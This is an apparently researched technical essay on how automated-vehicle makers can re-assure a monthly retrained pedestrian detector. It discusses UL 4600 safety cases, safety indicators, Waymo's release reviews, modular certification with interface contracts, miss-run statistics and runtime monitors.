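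UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, which matters during a gradual release. If half the fleet has the old detector and half has the new one, the manufacturer should expect eight late recognitions from the first half and three from the second. The total of 11 breaches the threshold, although the new version is comfortably within it. If the new version were instead the worse one, good results from the old version could keep the total within the threshold and hide the problem.

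Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading SPIs give warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not accept lagging SPIs alone, and monthly retraining shows why. If each of the 1,000 vehicles drives 1,000 kilometres a month, the fleet covers a million kilometres with each version. If the limit is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would take more than eight years to drive that distance once, and the manufacturer would have replaced the detector about a hundred times by then.

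A leading SPI can provide data much faster. Picardi and colleagues suggest checking whether a detected pedestrian suddenly vanishes or jumps to an impossible place, since real people do neither. The manufacturer could count such disappearances every day. After each retraining, however, it would have to confirm that they still predict late braking. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the forecasts from leading metrics with later lagging results.

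When a safety performance indicator (SPI) breaches its threshold, the manufacturer looks for the cause and responds. Fratrik and Nneji describe feedback into the vehicle's design, the safety case and the evaluation of risk. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that include lowering the vehicles' speed, changing the training data and grounding the fleet. They also propose "meta-SPIs" to test whether the indicators work. One would detect a crash that occurred without warning from any lower-level SPI. Another would detect a second breach of the same SPI before analysts had explained the first. This could easily happen at a company that issues a release every month. The proposal is early, and the group had not yet validated it.

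The process ends with a self-assessment, in which experts from the development team examine the technical substance, and an independent assessment. The independent assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor's report states how far the manufacturer has met the standard without disclosing the safety case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* confirms that the independent assessor may be an employee of the manufacturer.

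### A small argument before and after retraining

In an example of a safety argument, Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into claims that it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it cannot steer around them, each with its own evidence. The invented vehicle only brakes, so its argument differs slightly. Its top claim is that the risk of hitting a pedestrian or causing a crash by braking needlessly is acceptable throughout the operational design domain. Four sub-claims support it.

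| Sub-claim | Evidence | After the night-image update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector recognizes pedestrians in time to brake | Detection tests by day and night | Invalid |
| | 500,000 km of test driving without hazardous behaviour | Invalid |
| | Review of how well the training images cover the operational design domain | Needs a fresh reason |
| 2. The core brakes in time once the detector reports a pedestrian | Track tests of the brakes | Survives |
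| | Study that set the confidence threshold for braking | Needs a fresh reason |
| 3. The vehicle rarely brakes without cause | Rate of unnecessary braking on test drives | Invalid |
| 4. The manufacturer learns in time if any of these claims becomes false | Test of the data link from the vehicles | Survives |
| | Study that set the SPI thresholds | Needs a fresh reason |

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarizes UL 4600 as requiring that a valid argument support every claim with evidence, and that the evidence rest on factual, objective data. After the update, the argument fails the second requirement because three of the eight documents contain facts about a detector that the update removes, even though all eight are still in the folder and every sub-claim still appears to have support. The manufacturer can keep the wording of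 the top claim, but it can't assert the claim for the new version until it has repaired all four branches.

The three items that need a new reason are easier to overlook because no statement in the documents has become false. For example, suppose the core brakes when the detector's confidence reaches a threshold of 0.6, and the vehicle needs 35 metres to stop. The original study found that the old detector reached 0.6 at least 45 metres from a pedestrian. If the new detector reaches it at 40 metres on the same recordings, the manufacturer can keep the threshold, but the new comparison is now the reason for it. If the new detector reaches 0.6 only at 30 metres, the vehicle stops too late. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but it would also change the certified core, whose approval the manufacturer had hoped to leave alone.

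The review of the training images raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer had justified its original data by showing that the share of night images matched the share of driving done after dark. Adding night images breaks that match. The enlarged set may well be better, but the manufacturer needs another argument that it is suitable, such as the greater danger of driving at night.

The table lists the threshold study under the sub-claim about braking, so an engineer who reviewed only the sub-claim about detection would never open it. A diagram of the argument shows which evidence supports which claim, but it may not show that evidence in one branch depends on a component in another.

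### Finding the affected evidence

Cheng, Doan and colleagues address this problem in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022). They tag each piece of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and store the tagged items in a database. After a change, an engineer searches the database for the relevant tags and finds every matching item, whichever branch it belongs to. If someone had tagged the invented threshold study with "detector confidence", a search after retraining would find it.

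Where possible, the group also turns evidence into a measurement or formula that software can check. Its example is a vehicle in a factory that uses a camera and a neural network for emergency braking. The safety case treats false detections as harmless because whatever follows the vehicle keeps its distance. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

d(t) ≥ d_B and false detection at t → d(t′) > 0 for all t′ from t to t + t_B

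Here d is the distance to the follower, d_B is the follower's maximum braking distance, and t_B is the time the factory vehicle needs to stop. If the follower starts far enough back, the gap never closes to zero. If the factory introduces followers with a longer braking distance, the software can use the new value to check whether the assumption still holds. A factory can enforce a minimum following distance, but the hypothetical manufacturer can't control the driver behind on public roads, so it would have to replace the formula with a statistical claim.

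Cheng and colleagues distinguish changes by how much of the argument they affect. Some leave all the evidence valid, and engineers need only change a stored value. Others require engineers to collect data or improve the model until the evidence is valid again, as with the night-image update. A change in what the network does, such as labelling every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects, can require a new argument. The group built a research prototype that displays the argument and marks invalid evidence in red. The prototype shows that the queries work, but not that they find everything a careful reviewer would. The group suggests repeating some tests even when all the evidence appears valid, because the argument may have gaps.

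Other tools trace changes through links between the system's design and its safety case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one tool that relies on people to remove false alarms and another that works only with a particular template for machine-learning components. For a safety-critical detector, the tool's false alarms matter less than missed dependencies, which would leave outdated evidence in the safety case.

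### Limiting what has to be redone

Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a learned component's initial safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model and check that it still meets the requirements once installed. At each stage, they fill in a ready-made pattern of claims with their own evidence.

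Paterson and colleagues work through a road-sign detector and report other uses of AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. One earlier application was a satellite-based system for detecting wildfires. These cases show that developers in very different fields can follow the process and produce a complete argument, but they don't show that the process stops unsafe models. For monthly retraining, the work involved is the greater concern, since Picardi and colleagues say that current practice would mean applying all of AMLAS again after any change to the model.

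Their proposal, transfer assurance, aims to avoid this. While building the original safety case, developers identify the assumptions whose failure would undermine it and create monitors for them. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, human experts assess the effect on the argument. The developers then choose a way of retraining that keeps as much of the argument intact as possible. They might use transfer learning, freezing some layers of the network and training only the others. They would then reassess only the activities that the retraining affected.

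This could save work on the invented detector, since the manufacturer would not have to justify the labelling of its old images again, for instance. It is doubtful that it could also save tests, because even if the engineers froze the first layers, every daytime image would still pass through the retrained ones, so the answers could change. Picardi and colleagues illustrate their concept but report no trial, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partially re-assuring a model that learns in increments.

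The British safety consultancy Adelard assesses updates by asking what could be wrong with the claim that a change is safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such doubts "defeaters" in templates they wrote for the UK's defence laboratory. A manufacturer using their template for adaptation and change has to show that the agreed changes are adequate, that it will implement and deploy them correctly, and that its procedures can handle further changes.

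Several of the listed defeaters apply directly to monthly retraining. Engineers may be unable to trace a change in the model to a requirement, and the template suggests more testing in that case. Changes may also come too often for the framework to capture, in which case the manufacturer could define an acceptable range of change and add a separate monitor. Adelard also expects different versions to be on the road together and asks for evidence that they interact safely. One diagram rightly leaves a doubt about the retested model open after the new evidence arrives, because that evidence may not be enough to resolve it.

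Adelard discussed parts of the templates at two workshops with defence officials and outside experts, and left a fuller evaluation for later. Under the templates, regression tests should show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly includes a pattern for systems that keep changing, with claims that compare the new configuration with the previous one. Both approaches also need a comparison with a fixed baseline, or small monthly losses could add up unnoticed.

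### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, has published its approval process in unusual detail. According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies this process before making safety-relevant software updates, entering new areas or introducing new vehicles. A retrained pedestrian detector would presumably count as a safety-relevant update.

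Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria for the review. Some concern how the vehicle drives:

- avoiding collisions that other road users initiate
- predicted collision rates compared with human drivers
- blocking or delaying traffic
- obeying the rules of the road
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people
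- performance in situations that could cause severe injuries

The others cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements verification, bug handling, management of known risks and field monitoring. Several of these measure whether staff have completed a process properly, not how well the vehicle drives.

The owner of each method writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. It also approves the targets, which the company sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins.

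The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, cap the distance the fleet may drive, divide that distance among cities and require a gradual rollout. For the hypothetical update, a similar board might allow the new detector only in dry weather while engineers investigate reflections on wet roads.

Waymo compares each release with earlier ones and may use driving data from earlier versions if they remain relevant to the new version's behaviour. Reusing earlier data is reasonable for the brakes, but after retraining, somebody has to justify it for detection. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo scores the vehicle against a reference model in each scenario and then grades groups of scenarios, so a passing group score can hide a regression in individual scenarios. The separate reviews of severe situations and pedestrians offer some protection.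 Favarò and colleagues add that no criterion automatically overrides the others, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

Unlike the small argument about the invented detector, Waymo's safety case is mainly about the company's methods and governance. Waymo argues that these will keep risk acceptable from one release to the next if staff apply them consistently. Such an argument can remain valid after retraining because the process stays the same while the results change. But staff can follow a sound process and still approve a bad version, so the results for each release matter as much as the argument.

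Outsiders cannot see those results or the targets Waymo measured them against. Favarò and colleagues warn that the twelve criteria are not sufficient on their own. They also left out numerical benchmarks, saying that industry and regulators first need to discuss which measurements to use. A competitor could therefore adopt all twelve criteria, set easier targets and describe its process in almost the same words.

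### Objections to the safety-case approach

A safety case works for almost any design and lasts as long as the product. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe cameras, laser sensors or a type of network. A manufacturer can also argue for an update that nobody imagined when the vehicle was first approved, whereas a PCCP covers only the changes it lists. But this flexibility comes from giving the manufacturer a great deal of control over the argument, and critics object to how that control might work in practice.

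Confirmation bias is a danger because engineers who set out to argue that their vehicle is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. After eleven successful updates, they may read the twelfth set of results too generously. UL 4600 also gives them latitude to decide what counts as safe because, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, the standard defines "safe" by reference to the safety case they write.

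Adelard's defeaters are one response, since they require the writers to record reasons for doubt. Another is to separate the roles, as Waymo does. A team independent of those who developed or run the approval methods writes the safety case, the owners of the methods check the team's descriptions, and a third internal reviewer looks for bias. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) may be a better safeguard than either, because they count events such as late recognitions, which occur in the fleet whatever the engineers believe. But the engineers still choose what to count and where to set the threshold.

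Assessors have a conflict of interest if the manufacturer pays them. An employee who holds up a monthly release may have to explain the delay to the person who sets their salary. Hiring an outside firm helps only partly, because the firm will want to be hired again. Defenders of this arrangement can fairly reply that European manufacturers also pay the notified bodies that assess their medical devices, and that an audit of completeness and traceability leaves little room for favouritism. But such a narrow audit can also miss weak tests. An assessor would notice if the invented safety case had no test of unnecessary braking, but might accept a test that included hardly any wet roads.

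Safety cases also tend to lag behind the software. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) reports that companies wanted to analyse only what had changed instead of rebuilding the whole safety case, and that it was unclear how often they should produce a new argument. The argument in the invented example fits in a small table, but six of its eight pieces of evidence need attention after every retraining, which adds up to 72 items a year. The safety case for a whole fleet will address thousands of questions, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

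Automation can take over part of this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that software regenerate evidence where that takes little effort, while people review complex or high-impact claims. For example, software is well suited to rerunning a fixed set of detection tests, but not to deciding whether those tests are still the right ones. It would also help if the manufacturer released no version until someone had signed off the updated argument. The documents then could not fall behind the software in the vehicles, and a shortage of reviewers would delay releases instead of weakening the review.

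None of these measures requires a decision by anyone outside the company. A manufacturer can follow UL 4600, choose its own level of acceptable risk, appoint an employee as assessor and release the update without any authority's approval. The regulator may get involved only later, through a recall. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, criticizes the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, for similar reasons. In his view, it means only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares it to describing food as non-toxic when people want to know whether it is edible. Waymo uses the industry's definition for its release approvals.

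Supporters of UL 4600 answer that engineers writing a standard should not decide how much risk the public must accept. UL explicitly leaves that question, along with liability and other legal matters, outside the standard's scope. A legislature can then set the required level of safety, as the trucking bill would by requiring at least the safety of vehicles without automated driving. If a similar rule covered the invented vehicle, its manufacturer would still have to repair the same six pieces of evidence every month, but it could no longer choose its own meaning of "safe".

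## Recertifying only the perception component

In the small safety case for the invented vehicle, six of the eight pieces of evidence need attention after every retraining, including a study of the certified core, whose code has not changed. Modular certification, the separate approval of components, would avoid much of that work. An assessor approves the core and the perception component, each on its own evidence, and connects the two approvals through an interface contract, a statement of what one component guarantees to another and under what assumptions. After an update, the manufacturer has to show only that the new detector meets the contract.

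### The argument for leaving the core alone

Call the contract C. The argument has two premises:

1. The core keeps the vehicle safe whenever the perception component meets C.
2. The retrained perception component meets C throughout the operational design domain.

If both premises are true, the vehicle is safe with the retrained detector. The first premise does not depend on weights, training images or version numbers, so the manufacturer can prove it once and reuse the proof. Only the second needs new evidence each month. A track test of the complete vehicle with the March detector cannot be divided in this way, because the result depends on both components. It is therefore weak evidence about the vehicle with the April detector.

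The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The second is the obvious one to dispute, since no detector meets a useful contract every time, but the argument also works with probabilities. Suppose the retrained detector violates the contract in at most one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and that when the detector meets the contract, the core fails in at most one in 100,000 encounters. The vehicle then fails in at most 11 of every 100,000 encounters, even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur in the same conditions.

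A contract also gives the manufacturer a fixed standard. When engineers compare each monthly version only with the one before, small losses can add up. Requiring every version to meet C keeps the total loss within the limit in C. Writing the contract forces engineers to state what the core needs. In the earlier example, the core depended on the detector's confidence scores, but the only record of this was a threshold study that a reviewer could easily overlook. A reviewer with a week can also examine one component more thoroughly than a whole vehicle.

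### Precedents in aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft as a whole, and when Rushby (2001) wrote *Modular Certification*, they had no established way to approve software separately from the aircraft. Rushby judged modular certification infeasible in its most general form, because engineers define the interfaces between components for normal operation, and a failure in one component can affect another in ways the interface doesn't cover. For example, the interfaces between Concorde and its tyres concerned loads and heat, but a disintegrating tyre could penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing.

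For software, Rushby considered a narrower version possible on three conditions. The first is partitioning, in which the shared computer prevents a faulty program from disturbing the memory, timing or communications of the others. The faulty program can then do harm only by sending wrong data or doing its own job badly. The second is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify each program using stated assumptions about the others and check that the others satisfy them. The third is that the assumptions cover failures as well as normal operation. For example, software that controls an engine's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but must do something safe if those data stop or become corrupt. Engineers also have to show that one program's failure does not cause a worse failure in the next.

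The hypothetical vehicle would need both kinds of guarantee. In normal operation, the detector must report pedestrians in time. If the camera fails, the detector must report the failure within a tenth of a second, and the core must then slow the vehicle. A missed pedestrian fits neither case well, because the detector is working as designed and reports no fault. The contract therefore has to state how many unreported misses the core must tolerate.

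Aviation has since adopted a limited form of modular approval. Many aircraft run several functions on shared computers, which is called integrated modular avionics. The American standards body RTCA published the guidance for certifying it, DO-297, in 2005. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular on using DO-297, describes how an applicant can earn credit for a module or application before it becomes part of a finished aircraft. The draft appeared on 4 May 2026, with comments due by 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair firms. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* describes a similar incremental approach.

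Two ideas in the FAA's draft would suit a retrained detector. A system is "composable" if adding an application does not invalidate what engineers have already verified about the applications on board. A module's "usage domain" is a complete list of the conditions its users must meet for it to keep its documented characteristics. If an installer meets those conditions, the module's evidence still applies. But the applicant remains responsible for showing that every component suits its new setting, even one the FAA has formally authorized. If someone changes a component, the applicant has to analyse the impact, put it back into the system and run regression tests.

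Ordinary software has qualified for this kind of reuse. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes a module that digitizes and compresses pilots' speech. Three companies put the module in prototype radios for an FAA programme, and one of them, Rockwell Collins, then used it in a radio certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800. The module also gained acceptance as a reusable component.

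Car suppliers do something similar under ISO 26262. A company that makes a brake controller may not know which cars will use it, so it develops the controller against assumed requirements and documents the assumptions. The carmaker then checks those assumptions against the actual vehicle.

| Precedent | What an assessor can reuse | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rushby's scheme | Proof that a program is safe under stated assumptions | Whether the other programs satisfy them and the partitioning works |
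| DO-297 | Evidence for a module, platform or application | Whether the installation stays within the usage domain |
| ISO 26262 component for an unknown vehicle | The supplier's safety analysis and tests | Whether the assumed requirements match the vehicle |

All three were developed for components with conventional specifications. The developers of a speech coder can specify its output for any input and trace each requirement to code, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, was written for deterministic, rule-based programs, as Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues note in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025). They keep the standard's usual processes for the conventional parts of a system and add a separate layer of checks on data and models for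 the learned part.

That proposal covers only software whose failure would have minor effects, and only models that stay fixed in operation. Sridhar and colleagues tried it on a detector that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The project scored lower because it had no structured process for updates after certification. Under their approach, a significant update may still require recertification. The precedents therefore support the premise about the conventional core much better than the premise about the learned detector.

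### Deriving a contract from the stopping distance

To write a contract for the invented detector, the engineers start with the brakes. Suppose the vehicle travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to respond to a report and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

The 35 metres in the earlier example would correspond to about 64 km/h on the same assumptions.

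If a pedestrian in the vehicle's path becomes visible at 30 metres, the vehicle can travel another 7 metres, which takes 0.5 seconds, before the core must receive a report. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in five consecutive frames and report them in time in the sixth. If it misses the sixth too, the vehicle is still moving at about 14 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

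The contract could therefore read as follows:

- **Assumptions:** The vehicle travels at no more than 50 km/h on a road where it can brake at 6 m/s². The camera supplies ten frames a second. The pedestrian is visible from 30 metres.
- **Guarantee:** The detector reports the pedestrian after at most five consecutive misses, with a confidence score of at least 0.6.

The contract should include the score because the core ignores any detection with a lower one. Without it, a retrained detector could report every pedestrian at 0.5 and satisfy the contract while the vehicle drove on. The contract should also limit processing time, since a larger network that takes a tenth of a second longer uses up one of the five frames. It would also have to limit false reports, because the core brakes after a single report. Requiring two successive reports would prevent some needless braking, but would reduce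 the number of tolerable misses to four.

The guarantee is useful only if its assumptions hold. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so even a perfect detector would report the pedestrian too late. The core has to drive more slowly in the wet, because the manufacturer cannot solve this problem by retraining.

Rushby's *Compositional Certification* sets two tests for a property in a contract. Engineers must be able to evaluate it at the interface, and it must combine with the properties of other components to give a result about the system. A limit on consecutive misses passes both, since engineers can count the misses in the detector's output and convert them into metres. Mean average precision, the score in the stop sign example, passes only the first, because engineers can calculate it easily but no formula converts a score of 0.90 into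 a stopping distance.

### Why accuracy per frame is not enough

Developers often report the share of individual frames in which a detector misses a pedestrian. Suppose that share is 5%. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in six frames in a row would be 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million, which an assessor might reasonably accept.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A dark coat against a dark wall is still there a tenth of a second later, so a detector that misses the person once is likely to do so again. Suppose each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. The chance of missing the first six frames is then:

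0.05 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.6%

This is about a million times higher, for a detector with exactly the same accuracy per frame.

Now suppose that retraining reduces the share of missed frames to 4% but raises the probability that a miss is followed by another miss to 0.9. These are round numbers and do not come from the earlier fleet counts.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 5% | 4% |
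| Probability that another miss follows a miss | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average length of a run of misses | 5 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing the first six frames | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The retrained detector misses fewer frames, but the vehicle performs worse with it. Runs of missed frames begin less than half as often but last twice as long on average. Retraining could easily have this effect if the new images eliminated brief lapses in detection but left the detector unable to recognize a few kinds of pedestrian at all. A developer who counted only missed frames would see a fifth fewer of them and could overlook the longer runs.

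Persistence can matter more than the miss rate. If the retrained detector missed only 2% of frames with the same persistence, it would still miss the first six frames in 1.2% of approaches. If the miss rate stayed at the original 4%, the developers would have to reduce the probability of a repeated miss from 0.9 to below 0.48 to bring such failures down to one in 1,000 approaches. Tests for the contract therefore have to count runs of misses in continuous recordings, which takes more data than scoring separate images.

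### From a safety target to a model's score

Engineers can also derive the score a model needs from a safety target for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as minor. The safety assessment still allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

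The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at up to 6 m/s². By the same formula as for the car, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect signs from as far away as 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm a sign. In that time, the network examines twelve images. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order, so seven misses cause a failure.

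Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial distribution to find the highest acceptable miss rate per image, which is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the system would fail to confirm a sign about five times in 100,000, below the limit of 20.

Pai acknowledges that images from a moving camera are not independent, but argues that a requirement can be set by assuming independence as long as it is verified with correlated data. If each miss were followed by another with probability 0.8, as in the old pedestrian detector, a network with the required 10% miss rate would miss the first seven images in 2.6% of approaches, which alone is about 130 times the limit on missed signs. An assessor should therefore treat the 10% as a target for developers and test the limit directly on real sequences of images.

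The calculation also leaves out false alarms and other objects that resemble the sign, so Pai describes the present requirements as too optimistic. For retraining, the calculation is useful mainly because it gives a reason for each number. If a new version misses 11% of images, the developers can calculate how much of the margin it has used up, at least under the simple model.

### Contracts for learned perception

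Pai describes earlier work on contracts for pedestrian detectors, which states the required performance as a guarantee under assumptions about the detector's inputs, and a later study that allows for uncertainty in the evidence. According to Pai, neither explains how to derive the required numbers from a safety target for the vehicle. Without that step, the manufacturer can show that a new version meets its contract but not that the contract is strict enough.

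Zheng and colleagues propose much richer contracts. A detector would report where and when it detected a pedestrian, the uncertainty of that detection, and the conditions in which its output should be reliable. It would report "unknown" when it could not meet its guarantee, so that the core could slow the vehicle. The guarantee could also vary with the situation, so engineers could use test data to set a larger bound on position errors at long range than at short range. The proposal is a research agenda and does not include a vehicle test of such a contract, but it draws on existing methods. Researchers have mathematically verified learned controllers, including an emergency-braking controller, together with models of the machines they control.

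Zheng and colleagues also want contracts to evolve with the model, its training data and experience in use. That keeps a contract accurate, but it can undo the contract's main benefit, because the core's proof applies only to the contract used in it. The manufacturer can keep the proof if the new contract guarantees at least as much under the same or weaker assumptions. For example, a detector that never misses more than three frames in a row can replace one that never misses more than five, but one that meets the five-frame limit only in dry weather cannot, unless the core's proof already excludes rain. A monthly update that needs a weaker contract therefore reopens the approval of the core.

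Allowing a detector to report "unknown" carries a similar risk. The detector could meet almost any contract by reporting "unknown" whenever a scene was difficult, but the vehicle would keep slowing down. The contract should limit how often the detector may report "unknown".

### Replacing learned modules under a fixed planner

Few experiments test module replacement directly. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained four modules in a simulated robot while keeping the layer that selected them fixed. The modules were arm controllers rather than detectors, but the release problem was much the same, since a retrained module comes with no list of what has changed. In the main task, two arms had to put a peg into a hole.

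To test a release check, the researchers damaged the modules by adding random noise to their weights, three times in each of four training runs. The check ran the current and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each. It accepted the new version only if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% lower than the current version's. It rejected all twelve damaged versions. This result was nearly certain in advance because the researchers had chosen enough noise to reduce the reward by clearly more than 10%. The measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%.

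The more informative result is that the check also rejected 22.5% of the versions that nobody had damaged, although some of these may really have been worse. The rate ranged from zero in two runs to 50% in another. At the average rate, a manufacturer with monthly releases would lose two or three releases a year, which seems tolerable for a pedestrian detector.

Without the check, the damaged versions reduced the reward by an average of 14.5%. The researchers also tried releasing every version and restoring the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent median. This caught nine of the twelve damaged versions, and all three misses came from the same run. In later tests with noise at most 40% as strong as before, this method never restored an earlier version because the drops in reward stayed below 15%.

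These results support testing before release, but they do little to support the modular argument, because the check scored the whole robot on the whole task and did not compare a module with a contract. The design also included a check that modules had compatible interfaces, but the released software did not include it.

The fixed layer was also much simpler than a planner. It passed control to the next module about every 62 steps, regardless of what the robot had achieved. The robot often put the peg in the hole and then lost it when another module took over. On average across four runs, the peg was still in place at the end of only 2.3% of the episodes in which the robot had succeeded at some point. For a single module with the same total training, the figure was 73%.

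The researchers then changed one rule, so that whichever module got the peg into the hole kept control. In a new set of episodes with the same weights, the share that stayed successful rose from 7% under the old schedule to 57%. The fault lay largely in the fixed layer, which depended on each module preserving what the previous one had achieved. Nobody had written that requirement down or trained the modules to meet it. A car manufacturer could make the same mistake in the first premise by proving its core safe under a contract that omits something the core needs.

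### Monitors and backup controllers

The manufacturer can also reduce how much the core relies on the detector. A runtime monitor checks the system while the vehicle is driving and triggers a safer response when a check fails. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, a complex learned controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a check fails. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, all of which can stay the same when the learned part changes.

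Some of the contract's assumptions are easy to monitor. The core can check that ten frames arrive every second and that the images are bright and sharp enough, and slow the vehicle if either check fails. At 40 km/h, the vehicle stops in 16 metres and can tolerate twelve consecutive misses instead of five. The retrained detector would then report a pedestrian too late in 1.1% of approaches instead of 2.4%. The old version's rate would fall by a larger proportion, from 1.6% to 0.3%, because its runs of misses are shorter.

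A backup with its own sensor can deal with some of the remaining misses. Suppose the core also had a radar that triggered the brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path. The radar would not need to recognize people, so its software could be conventional and stay the same from month to month. If it failed in one in 100 approaches, independently of the detector, both would fail in about 2.4 of every 10,000. But heavy rain might affect both. If the radar failed in 30% of the approaches in which the detector failed, both would fail in about 70 of every 10,000, roughly 30 times as many. The backup's independence therefore needs as much evidence as its accuracy.

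Like the safety performance indicators described earlier, monitors that rely on the detector's output cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. Monitors that use its confidence scores may also need new thresholds after each retraining. Zheng and colleagues suggest setting thresholds by testing near known failures, but acknowledge that the results are not formal guarantees.

A response meant to be safer can also be dangerous. Hard braking may cause a rear-end crash, and a vehicle that stops whenever it is uncertain may block a junction. A monitor that intervenes too often can look excellent if engineers count only the hazards it prevents.

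Qin and colleagues made this mistake with their own robot. They built a safety layer that could block movements, and it removed 98% to 100% of violations in five one-arm tasks, mainly by stopping the robot. In a two-arm task, it removed only 35% because it monitored just one arm. The engineers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the layer cancelled 75% to 100% of movements across the six tasks. The robot completed none of the tasks, but it had also failed five of them without the layer. The experiment therefore shows how misleading the violation count was, but not how much the layer normally lowers the success rate.

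Qin and colleagues recommend testing a safety layer on movements known to be good before testing it on dangerous ones. The hypothetical manufacturer could replay ordinary journeys and count how often its monitor would have braked unnecessarily. If the monitor used the detector's scores, the manufacturer would have to repeat that test after every retraining. If it used the radar backup instead, the manufacturer could keep the earlier results for as long as the radar, the braking rules and the traffic stayed much the same.

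## When the whole system has to be examined again

The modular argument holds only if the contract covers everything the certified core depends on and the retrained detector satisfies that contract. Supporters of whole-system certification doubt that a manufacturer can establish either condition without examining the complete vehicle. They would approve only the integrated system, so changing a part would reopen the approval of the whole system.

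### Accidents without a faulty part

Nancy Leveson argued in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that safety is a property of a system, because the hazards that matter arise from how its parts interact. Engineers can trace a hazard from the system down to the behaviour of its components, but they cannot conclude that the whole is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation.

Leveson gives the example of inertial reference software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which built up horizontal speed faster, and this made a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The guidance failed, and the rocket broke up shortly after launch.

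In a second column for Communications of the ACM, published in 2023, Leveson and John Thomas write that when software is involved, the most common accidents are those in which the components satisfy their requirements. The invented vehicle could have such an accident. Suppose the core is braking for a pedestrian who then walks behind a parked van. The detector correctly reports nobody in view, the core releases the brakes as its designers intended, and the pedestrian steps out ten metres ahead.

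Defenders of modular certification reply that a requirement was missing and belongs in the contract. The contract could, for example, require the core to remember a hidden pedestrian for a few seconds. For Ariane, a list of the conditions under which the software's evidence applied, including the highest horizontal speed, would have given somebody a reason to check the new rocket against it. Defenders can also point out that the invented detector's engineers derived its contract from the vehicle's stopping distance, working down from the system as Leveson recommends. But someone has to think of a requirement before writing it into a contract, and an engineer who looks only at the detector is unlikely to think of the van.

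Specialists from industry and universities took a middle position at a 2024 seminar, reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). They considered a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, since only systems are safe or unsafe, but they still wanted to measure components against performance requirements derived from the safety of the whole system. They called for a systematic way to derive these requirements, which suggests that calculations like the one from the stopping distance are still far from routine.

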